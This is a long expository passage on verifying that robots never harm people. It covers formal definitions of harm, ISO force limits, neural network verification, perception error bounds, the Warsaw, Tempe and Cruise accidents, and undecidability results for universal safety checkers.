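Now suppose there was a one in ten chance that she would have woken up and walked out unhurt. Compared with staying outside, the rescue has an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and an expected benefit of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The difference, 0.70, equals the rise in her average score from 0.1 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the change in average score. A robot that only maximises average scores therefore accepts any harm that brings a slightly larger benefit.

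Doctors are more careful than that. In an example from the same paper, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while drug B cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% survive. But one in ten patients who take drug B die when they would have recovered without it, whereas drug A kills nobody. Survival statistics can't show this difference, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

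This makes harm harder to verify than distance. The cart's safety property applies to each run of the model separately and requires the gap to stay above zero. Counterfactual harm compares the actual run with the one that would have happened under the default, and a sound over-approximation includes every run that could have happened without identifying that one. A verifier could prove an action harmless by showing that its worst outcome is at least as good as the default's best outcome. The rescue fails this test because the best outcome of staying outside is that she walks out unhurt.

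Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for her than the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call it strict harm if, in addition, the alternative would not really have left her worse off.

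One test for whether an action caused an injury is to change the action, hold some other facts as they actually were, and see whether the injury still happens. Suppose a robot arm crushes a worker's hand just before a second arm would have crushed it anyway. The worker would have been no better off if the first arm had missed him, yet it plainly harmed him. The test gives this result if we hold fixed the fact that the second arm never crushed his hand.

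In the fire case, one can remove the pull while holding fixed the fact that the woman did not burn. She is then unhurt, so if the default level is being unhurt, the robot harmed her, though not strictly, because without the pull she would actually have died. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict about a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash. But they find no harm when a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm, unless a gentler rescue was possible. Their model of that case has no separate variable for drowning to hold fixed. The verdict therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides up the events, as well as on the default.

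The table assumes that the woman would certainly have died in the fire, and that the model has a separate variable for burning.

| Definition and baseline | If every rescue breaks a rib | If a gentler rescue was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, default action "stay outside" | no harm | no harm |
| Counterfactual, default action "rescue her gently" | baseline not available | harm of 0.2 |
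| Causal, default level "unhurt" | harm, but not strict harm | strict harm |
| Causal, default level "alive with a broken rib" | no harm | no harm |

Each group has a counterexample to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here should be no treatment.

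In their own counterexample, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to rescue him, and another shoots him because the officer didn't. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have saved him, so under the causal definition the officer harmed him.

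Both groups accept that somebody has to choose the baseline. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, and Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about it. The list of available actions matters just as much. In the car example, the manufacturer gives the car only two options, hitting the fence or hitting the stationary vehicle ahead. The injured driver adds a third, alerting him so that he can steer around the vehicle. If he is right that he could have done so, the car strictly harmed him. Leaving gentler options out of the model could therefore help a manufacturer prove that its robot never strictly harms anyone.

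### Young's argument that no specification of harm is complete

If every definition depends on such choices, perhaps no specification can capture harm completely. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) claims to prove that none can, using information theory.

Let O be the true classification of situations into harmful and harmless, and let I be the information in a specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain one is, on average, about whether a situation is harmful before consulting the specification. It is one bit if half of all situations are harmful, and less if harm is rarer. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

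I(O;I) < H(O)

so that some uncertainty always remains. The proof sketch has two steps. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. But a perfect specification would fully determine O, which contradicts this.

The first step is a mistake because a thing can be external to a specification and still have an exact copy inside it. Suppose a robot can face only four equally likely situations. Closing a door on a hand and dropping a patient are harmful, while closing a door on nothing and putting down a tray are not. A designer writes these four verdicts in a table. H(O) is one bit, and the table supplies that bit, so I(O;I) equals H(O).

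The mutual information between O and I is I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I), where H(O|I) is the uncertainty about O that remains for someone who has the specification. Young's theorem requires this remainder to be above zero, and the proof sketch assumes that it is. Young compares a specification with a map, which cannot contain everything about its territory. But O is only a list of yes-or-no answers, which a specification could reproduce exactly.

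A better argument might start by assuming that there are infinitely many possible situations. There are more ways to divide these into harmful and harmless than there are finite specifications, so most divisions have no finite specification. But some do, such as "harmful if and only if the force exceeds 100 newtons", and anyone making the argument would have to show that the correct division isn't one of them.

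Young also defines semantic entropy, which measures how widely people's interpretations of a concept vary, and conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with a concept whose semantic entropy is above zero. To support this, Young infers a gap from H(O) being above zero. The four-situation example refutes this inference too, since H(O) is one bit there and the gap is zero. Young suggests measuring the gap by asking people to label a thousand medical emergencies and comparing their answers with a system's predictions. This test could show that one system falls short, but not that every possible system must.

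A weaker point still holds, which is that people disagree about harm and revise their views. If half of a hospital's patients regard being lifted without warning as harm and the other half don't, no single table matches both groups. A table that satisfies everyone today may be wrong in ten years, for instance if people start counting kinds of emotional harm that they now ignore. Even if a table were perfect, its designer would have no independent copy of O to check it against.

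A designer could deal with disagreement about the word "human" by protecting whatever counts as human on any acceptable reading. The same policy runs into trouble sooner with "harm", because avoiding harm on one reading can mean causing it on another. If a confused patient tries to leave the ward at night, a robot could harm him on one reading by stopping him and on another by letting him go. Young concedes that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm, and engineers have mostly kept to physical harm.

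### Force and pressure as stand-ins for harm

Engineers replace harm with a measurable stand-in. For industrial robots that work next to people, the best-known stand-ins are the force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. The limits vary by body part and appear in an annex marked "informative", meaning they are guidance, not requirements.

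Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits to experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed an instrument against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded when pain began. They applied the load slowly, as when a robot clamps a hand against a table. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the load.

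A robot controls its speed more directly than the force of a collision, so engineers have to convert one into the other. The specification treats flesh as a spring of stiffness k. Suppose that a part of the robot with effective mass M hits a body part with effective mass m at speed v. When the spring is fully compressed, both move together, and the spring has absorbed an energy of μv²/2, where μ = Mm/(M + m). A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting F to the limit for that body part gives the highest permitted speed:

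v = F/√(μk)

In an invented example, a robot part has a mass of 6 kg, a person's hand and forearm have a mass of 3 kg, the contact stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre and the force limit is 200 newtons. The robot may move at up to about 0.63 metres per second. If the hand is trapped against a table, it can't move away, so the reduced mass μ rises to the robot's full 6 kg and the force limit falls to 100 newtons. The permitted speed drops to about 0.18 metres per second.

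A verifier can prove that the force stays below F in every run of the model. Whether this protects anyone depends on where F came from. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the existing limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. To get better ones, they tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, using a hand-cranked press for pinching and a pendulum for impacts. The participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so they wouldn't tense their muscles before an impact. The load rose until they reported slight pain.

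Men and women had different thresholds at some places on the body, so a limit depends on whom it is meant to protect. The study has no measurement for the neck muscle, one of the places where a collision could do the most damage. Physicians ruled out tests there because a blow could affect nearby nerves with unpredictable consequences.

A limit can also be less strict than it sounds. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* follows ISO/TS 15066 in using the third quartile of the measured thresholds as the representative value, which means that about three-quarters of the participants felt pain at or below it. The value for pain onset was lower than the limits in the specification, so most of these participants would have felt some pain from a contact that the limits allow. But the researchers found only minor bruises, and in very few people, even after loads that were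 as painful as the participants could bear, so the limits look fairly cautious as a proxy for injury.

They also leave a lot out. The Mainz participants were healthy adults, so their results don't show what load is safe for a child or for someone with brittle bones. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* points out that the 29 places are small areas of the body, and most earlier studies measured only pinching or clamping. Psychological injury is missing altogether. A robot could terrify a patient with dementia every night without touching him, and a proof about contact force would still hold. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather lists emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook.

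### Robots that the standards do not cover

Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the ISO standard for industrial robot applications, included the contact limits unchanged. The revised standard treats only applications, and no longer robots themselves, as collaborative. This makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper may be dangerous with a knife.

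The standard, ISO (2025), excludes healthcare, consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, and robots that lift or transport people. It would not cover the robot in the burning room, or most of the hospital and household robots that people have in mind when they ask for a guarantee. An engineer can use its limits for such a robot, but then has to justify them for the people the robot will meet.

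Walking robots may have no safe way to stop. The cart and the arm are much less dangerous once they are at rest, but a two-legged robot that loses power can fall over, perhaps onto the person it was avoiding.

ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards don't cover these robots because ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in industry. In June 2026, ISO listed the new standard as a committee draft under review. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the final version may not appear before 2028. It will apply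 only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access.

Other documents fill little of this gap. DIN's *ISO 18646-5* (2026) lists a July 2026 edition of a standard for testing the walking performance of legged service robots, not their safety. For homes, ISO is revising its 12-year-old requirements for personal care robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but proposes no test methods and sets no limits, such as a safe contact force between a humanoid and a child. The trade site Robot Today claims that only China has a complete national standard for humanoids, HEIS 2026. It says this standard certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American practice is to certify the workplace application.

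### What "never" adds

Zanella and colleagues note that ISO's standards are meant to reduce risk to an acceptable level. The claim "this robot will never harm a human" sets a stricter requirement.

In a safety theorem, "never" means "in no run of the model", and a proof can establish this. Outside the model, there is always some chance that an assumption is false. A robot therefore couldn't follow a rule that permits an action only if the probability of harm is exactly zero. The rule would forbid the robot to move, but also to stand still, because somebody could trip over it, and to switch itself off, because its battery could catch fire.

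Under the counterfactual definition, doing nothing causes no harm if it is the default action, so the robot always has one permitted option, but it may have no others. Rescuing the woman from the fire has an expected harm of 0.02, because she might have walked out unhurt, so a robot with this rule would leave her there.

As a compromise, Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from each outcome's score. The number λ measures how much worse it is to cause harm than to miss out on an equal benefit, and "never" corresponds to an infinite λ. In the fire, staying outside scores 0.1 and the rescue scores 0.8 − 0.02λ, so the robot goes in as long as λ is below 35.

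A moderate aversion to harm can reduce expected harm with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Raising the harm aversion λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose only from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day, and in the model, a dose can have 90% less expected harm with only 2% less effect. An infinite λ would rule out the drug, because every dose in the model leaves some patients worse off than no treatment.

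The usual alternative is to let the robot do anything whose probability of harm is below a threshold, for example one in a million. This is weaker than "never", because a robot that obeys the rule may still injure someone, and small risks add up over many movements. Someone also has to decide what the threshold applies to. If it applies to each movement, a programmer can satisfy it by dividing one risky movement into ten smaller ones without reducing the total risk. A simple threshold also takes no account of the reason for the risk, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking someone's rib counts the same whether the robot is fetching a newspaper or carrying her out of a fire.

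### Harm by inaction

The second clause of Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from allowing a human being to come to harm through inaction. Richens and colleagues ask whether a similar clause in his later "zeroth law" refers to causing harm by inaction or merely failing to benefit someone.

Under both formal definitions, whether someone causes harm depends on the baseline. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who neglects a treatment that the guidelines require with a passer-by who has no duty to the patient. The doctor's default action is to treat, so doing nothing can be harmful, whereas the passer-by's default is to do nothing, so he harms nobody, even if most people would think badly of him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who relies on tips for much of his income, but not a waiter in a European country where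 nobody expects one.

Asimov's clause contains no such limit on a robot's duties. Combined with a ban on any probability of harm, it removes the robot's only remaining option, so no program can satisfy the specification. The robot may not stay outside the burning room, because the woman would probably die, and it may not go in, because it might break her rib.

A threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If two people are lying in the fire and the robot can carry only one, every option leaves someone with a high probability of dying. The clause also sets no clear limit on what the robot must do to prevent harm. A delivery robot could prevent more injuries by abandoning its parcels to guard a dangerous crossing, or by taking away people's ladders.

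Designers can write a narrower duty instead. A specification might require that, when the fire alarm sounds and a sensor registers a person in the room, the robot reaches her within sixty seconds and keeps the contact force below a stated limit. This is a liveness property with a deadline, and designers could prove it if they assume that the door opens and the floor holds. Someone would still have to choose the force limit, which could reasonably be high enough to break a rib if the building is burning.

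## How sensors and classifiers connect the proof to the world

A duty that begins when "a sensor registers a person" is only as reliable as the sensor. The proofs about motion have the same weakness. The theorem for the cart is about the distance between the cart and a person, but the controller receives only an estimate of that distance, which software calculates from reflected light. The theorem's guarantee holds only if the estimate is close enough to the true distance.

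Suppose a nurse walks towards the cart. A laser pulse bounces off her uniform and returns to the scanner. Software groups neighbouring returns into an object, labels the object, estimates its position and speed, and copies the result into the variable that stands for the obstacle in the proof. Every step adds a domain assumption:

| Step | What the proof assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Light or a laser pulse returns from the person | Enough of it reaches the sensor from everyone in range. | Fog scatters it, black cloth absorbs it, or a linen trolley hides a child. |
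| Software detects an object | Everyone in range ends up on the list of objects. | The software discards the returns as steam, or merges a man leaning on a wall with the wall. |
| A classifier labels the object | The label is right, or a wrong label doesn't make the robot less careful. | A man in a wheelchair gets the label "furniture", and the robot expects him to stay put. |
| A tracker estimates position and speed | The errors stay below known limits. | Two people cross paths, and the tracker swaps them. |
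| The program copies the estimate into the model's variable | The number means what the variable means. | The tracker reports the centre of the body, but the proof needs the nearest point, which may be an outstretched hand. |

A wider gap easily makes up for small measurement errors, but it can't protect someone who is missing from the list. At 1 metre per second, the cart needed a gap of 1.45 m to a walking person. If the measured position can be wrong by 10 cm and is up to 0.2 seconds old, the person may be 10 cm nearer than measured and have walked another 32 cm since. The cart therefore has to measure a gap of at least 1.87 m, assuming it corrects for its own movement.

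Speed is harder to measure than position. Two positions taken a tenth of a second apart, each up to 10 cm wrong, can give a speed that is wrong by 2 metres per second, which is more than walking pace. Trackers get better estimates by combining many measurements, but this only works if the measurements are all of the same person. The proofs for the cart and the robot arm avoid the problem by assuming the same top speed for everyone, so they need only positions.

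### What neural network verification proves

The label usually comes from a neural network, which is a very long formula containing numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted. Because it is a formula, one can prove theorems about it. The most common kind of theorem concerns a single image. Let x₀ be the image, f(x₀) the label that the network gives it, and ε a small number. The theorem is

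for every image x: if |x(i) − x₀(i)| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f(x) = f(x₀)

This property, called local robustness, means that the label stays the same if the brightness of each pixel changes by no more than ε. The theorem rules out the tiny misleading changes mentioned earlier, but only for this image and only up to ε.

A toy network with only two pixels shows how a verifier can prove this. The network calculates

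a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

score = a − b + 0.25

and gives the label "pedestrian" if the score is above zero. For an image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, the score is 0.35. Now let each pixel vary by 0.1. Then a lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and b lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Taking the lowest a and the highest b gives a score of −0.05, so the proof fails.

This failure is a false alarm, because a is lowest when x₁ is 0.5 and b is highest when x₁ is 0.7, and x₁ can't be both. The verifier splits the problem in two. If x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.6, b is at most 0.4 and the score is at least 0.05. If x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.7, a is at least 0.3 and the score is again at least 0.05. The score is positive in both halves, so the label can't change. The bounds soundly over-approximate what the network can do, and splitting makes them tighter. Real verifiers use more sophisticated bounds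 but also split, and each further split can double the number of cases.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far such tools have come. Eleven teams entered, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the 2026 contest, either with a proof or with a counterexample. The largest network had 138 million parameters. That sounds close to what a robot might use, but the properties are very modest:

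| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | The advice to turn meets ten stated conditions. |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million parameters | The label survives small changes, to anything from one pixel to all of them. |
| Classifier for objects in a room | up to 7.4 million parameters | The label survives a camera movement of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. |
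| Simplified object detector (based on YOLOv2) | images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box in the output still identifies the same object. |

A camera on a moving robot shakes by much more than a hundredth of a millimetre.

Proofs often fail even for tiny images. One network in the contest, trained specifically to make proofs easier, correctly classifies 84% of images of 32 × 32 pixels. For 66% of the images, a verifier could prove that the network would keep the correct label under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. With changes of up to 8/255, a similar network got 57% right, and the verifier could prove that the correct label would hold for 35%. For one wider network, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer on 14% of the images.

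The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The runner-up, which two researchers had built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had no such failures. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can depend on the machine. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs of the properties they claim to have verified. An independent checker could then confirm those proofs.

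### Why "every pedestrian is detected" has no specification

Local robustness is easy to mistake for a guarantee that the network recognises people. That guarantee would look like this:

for every scene s: if Pedestrian(s), then f(camera(s)) = "pedestrian"

Here camera(s) is the image the camera would record of the scene s, including any dirt on the lens and glare from a low sun. The robustness theorem involves only images and arithmetic, so a computer can work with it directly. The formula about pedestrians also uses the function "camera" and the predicate "Pedestrian", and nobody has written down either.

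A specification that left out the scene would have to define the set of images that show a pedestrian. If a computer could apply that definition to any image, the definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. Engineers train networks on examples because nobody knows how to write such a definition. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask what the specification would be for a module in a car that tells humans from other objects, and they think that specifications for learned components may sometimes be impossible to write. A hand-written program for the same task would have no specification either, so the difficulty doesn't come from neural networks.

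Proving that a network is robust does not show that it detects people correctly. If the network labels a woman "lamp post", a developer may be able to prove that it will keep doing so for every small change to the image. If she then takes one step, the edge of her dark coat moves across a white wall, and the pixels there change by perhaps a hundred times as much as 2/255, so the new image is far outside the region that the theorem covers. A developer could prove robustness for a million test images and still have no theorem about most of the images in between.

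Robohub's *Perfecting self-driving cars* presents research that aims to guarantee that cars obey Asimov's First Law, and it cites the verification of a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft as a recent success. The networks of this kind in the competition receive five numbers that describe the two aircraft, such as the distance between them. A requirement can therefore express "the other aircraft is near" as an inequality, whereas no inequality between pixels means that a pedestrian is near. Other equipment in the aircraft has already produced the five numbers, so the proof begins after most of the steps in the chain from light to variable.

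Seshia and colleagues propose specifying how the whole car should behave instead of specifying the classifier. The car must keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. This rule is much easier to write than a specification for the classifier because it mentions neither pedestrians nor learning. It resembles the rule for the delivery robot that treats every obstacle as a person. *VERIFAI* (2019), a software toolkit, uses such specifications to test cars in simulation, generating scenes and looking for ones in which the car breaks the rule. A misread label counts as a failure only if it leads to a violation. This is a good way to find faults, though a simulated image may differ from what a real camera would record.

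Proving that the whole car meets its specification requires an assumption about what its cameras and classifiers output. Without one, the proof would have to hold even if they detected nothing.

### Perception contracts

A developer can work backwards from the safety proof to find out how accurate the perception has to be. Researchers call the resulting assumption a perception contract. For the cart at 1 metre per second, ignoring delays, it could be:

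for every person at a true distance d of 1.45 m or less: the list contains an object at an estimated distance of at most d + 0.1 m

Suppose the cart accelerates only if every estimated distance is above 1.55 m. If someone is really within 1.45 m, the contract guarantees that the list includes an object at 1.55 m or less, so the cart brakes. The proof about motion therefore still holds when the cart uses the estimate instead of the true distance.

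This contract requires far less than detecting every pedestrian. The software may overlook people at the far end of the corridor, label a patient as a trolley, or report someone who isn't there. It may also report people as nearer than they are, since that only makes the cart more cautious. A developer could also allow the software to lose track of a person briefly, as long as the cart keeps clear of everywhere that person could have reached in the meantime, as the shield for robot arms does.

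But the contract is about real people in corridors, so a proof about the software alone cannot establish it. The usual method is to compare the estimates with true positions in many recorded scenes, using a motion-tracking system, for example, to measure the true positions. People decide what counts as a person in the recordings, and their judgement replaces the missing definition of a person for those scenes only.

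### Error bounds from recorded scenes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such recordings into an error bound that holds with a stated probability. Suppose a hospital has 999 recorded scenes, each with one person whose true position is known. The developer calculates the error in the estimated position for each scene, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the 990th as the bound. If a new scene comes from the same source as the recordings, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than the bound is at least 99%.

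With n recordings and an accepted failure rate of α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The method needs no knowledge of how the network works, so it suits networks that are too large for exact verification. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include it as an option. Ladner and colleagues note that it gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

A missed person counts as an infinite error. If the software misses a person in ten of the 999 scenes, the 990th error is infinite and the method gives no useful bound. This makes sense, because software that misses 1% of people can't have a 99% guarantee.

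The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the new scene could just as well have been any of the recorded ones. Recordings from one hospital may not represent another with glass doors and darker floors. The robot's own behaviour can also break the assumption. If the developer uses the new bound to let the cart drive closer to people, the cart will encounter people at distances that were rare in the recordings.

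The 99% is also an average over all scenes. If one scene in a hundred shows a person in a wheelchair, the software could miss that person every time and still meet the bound in 99% of scenes. A developer can reduce this problem by calculating separate bounds for different groups or situations, if there are enough recordings of each. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes this approach, using bounds that depend on the state of the system. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) instead replaces the perception software with a probabilistic model that errs on the side of caution.

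One per cent is a high failure rate for software that runs ten times a second. It allows six failures a minute on average, and they won't be spread evenly, because if the software misses someone in one image, it is likely to miss them in the next. The developer can treat a whole trip as one recording and use the largest error of the trip. With 999 recorded trips, the bound then holds throughout the next trip with a probability of at least 99%. To limit failures to one trip in a million, the method needs at least 999,999 recorded trips.

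A runtime monitor can check some of these assumptions, such as whether there is enough light. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) considers a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain conditions. If visibility gets worse, the car has to detect the change and determine how it affects safe driving. Zou points out that neural networks trained to predict how a scene will develop usually contain no explicit statement of such limits. A network may have learned that collisions are more common in fog without representing how thick the fog can be before its estimates become unreliable.

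### Warsaw, 1993

The mismatch between a sensor's signal and what it is taken to mean predates neural networks. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw and ran off the end of the runway, killing two of the 70 people on board.

Spoilers (panels that rise from the wings) and reverse engine thrust help an airliner slow down after landing. Either can be disastrous in flight, so the software blocks them until the aircraft is on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground", so the designers used conditions that sensors could measure. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers could extend if the main landing-gear legs on both sides each carried at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning at more than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required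 load on both legs.

The crew had received a warning of sudden changes in the wind and, following the flight manual, approached faster than usual. By then a storm front was passing over the airport, and they landed with a strong tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Between those points, the aircraft covered more than a quarter of the 2,800-metre runway without spoilers or reverse thrust. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel speed, took about another four seconds to start working. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots (133 kilometres per hour) and hit an embankment.

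Two different assumptions connect the signal with the ground:

if Signal, then OnGround

if OnGround, then Signal

The first was true at Warsaw, because the spoilers stayed retracted until the aircraft had touched down, but the second was false for nine seconds. An aircraft can roll on one landing gear leg, and wheels on a wet runway may turn too slowly to meet the other condition.

Whether a proof would have exposed this fault depends on what the designers set out to prove. A proof that the spoilers never extend in flight needs only the first assumption, so it would have succeeded without anyone thinking about wet runways. To prove that the spoilers extend within two seconds of touchdown, someone would have had to write down the second assumption, that an aircraft on the ground always has weight on both legs or wheels spinning fast on both sides. A pilot could then have objected that it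 is normal to land on one side first in a crosswind. The requirement about flight is a safety property, while the one about touchdown has the form of a liveness property with a deadline, so a team that verified only safety properties would have missed the fault.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

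The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, with labels that included "vehicle" and "bicycle", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported from the investigation. According to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, the system reset its tracking with each new label, so it didn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it classified her as a stationary obstacle and planned to swerve around her. Moments later it reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. The label "pedestrian" might not have helped much, since the design didn't account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, as she did.

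The car had enough room to stop. It was driving at 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second, so it was more than 100 metres away when it first detected her. A car that brakes at 7 m/s², a typical figure for hard braking on a dry road, needs about 29 metres to stop from that speed, or 49 metres if it starts braking a second later. The car could have stopped without identifying what was in the road if its software had treated the object as something that might move into its lane.

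Uber's system was built on several false assumptions, including that people cross only at crosswalks and that an object with a new label is a new object, with no past movement to consider. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking, and its own system relied on the human operator to intervene in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

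An attempt at a proof would very probably have exposed the assumption about crosswalks. To prove that the car never hits a pedestrian, a developer has to limit where pedestrians can go next, and would have had to write down that nobody outside a crosswalk steps into the road. Few reviewers would have accepted that. It is less certain that the attempt would have exposed the erased history. If the model let labels change at any moment, a model checker could have found a run in which a pedestrian's label alternates as she crosses the road, but if the model gave each object one fixed label, the proof would have passed. The attempt would also have exposed the reliance on the operator, but reviewers might well have accepted it because watching the road was the operator's job.

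Treating every detected object as a possible pedestrian would have brought back false alarms. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering in their system because these behaved erratically. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun to brake more than four seconds before impact.

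### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but also hit her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres, with part of her body underneath the car. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. They reported in January 2024 that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, because it had lost track of where the woman was. The car was supposed to clear the lane after a side impact but stay where it was after a frontal collision with a pedestrian. While the car was dragging her, one of its cameras captured her legs, but the software didn't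 identify them as part of a person.

Pulling over after a side impact was meant to be a safe fallback, but it assumed that nobody was in the car's path or underneath it, which was false in this case. Unlike a spring-loaded brake, this fallback requires accurate information about the car's surroundings at a moment when a collision may have just damaged its sensors or disrupted its software.

The usual collision proofs would not have exposed this fault. They assume a top speed for people, which a person thrown into the road by another car can exceed. Many models also represent a car as a rectangle on a flat map, so they cannot represent a person underneath the car, just as the model of the hospital door had no gap for a finger.

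A proof would have helped if someone had specified what the car must do after a collision. "The car does not move while a person is under it or touching it" is easy to write, but proving it requires assuming that the software always locates the person correctly after an impact, which is when it is most likely to be wrong. A simpler specification avoids this assumption by requiring the car, after contact with anything that might be a person, to stay still until a person has looked underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in cases like this one.

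## Whether any procedure could check every robot

Each proof described so far concerns one robot or one kind of shield, and people had to supply its key idea. It would be much easier if a single program could read any robot's software and report whether the robot is safe. Mathematicians have proved that no such program can exist, even if everyone agrees on what counts as safe. Their theorems rule out much less than some researchers have concluded. Those researchers took them to mean that nobody can guarantee the safety of an intelligent machine.

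### A robot that does the opposite

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever, a question known as the halting problem. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result to other properties of a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it produces for its inputs. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, which is easy to check.

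For any program T, one could build a robot that stands still while it runs T and swings its arm into the nearest person if T ever stops. This robot is unsafe if and only if T stops, so a procedure that could check every robot for safety would also solve the halting problem of determining whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

A diagonal argument reaches the same conclusion more directly. Suppose that a universal checker exists, and write a robot program that does the following:

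1. It runs the checker on its own program text. (Programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text.)
2. If the checker's answer is "safe", the robot hits someone.
3. If the answer is "unsafe", the robot stands still forever.

If a robot consults the checker and then does the opposite of what it predicts, either answer the checker gives is wrong, and a checker that never answers also fails. Improving the checker doesn't help, because someone can write a new robot that does the same with the improved version.

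### Robots that run indefinitely

Rice's theorem concerns programs that take an input and calculate an output. But a robot's program keeps running, reacts to its surroundings and must choose each action within a limited time. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) therefore proved separate results for robots.

The robots considered here repeatedly sense their surroundings, plan what to do and act. An observer who can read a robot's whole program and watch what it does must say whether the robot will always obey some rule, such as a legal code.

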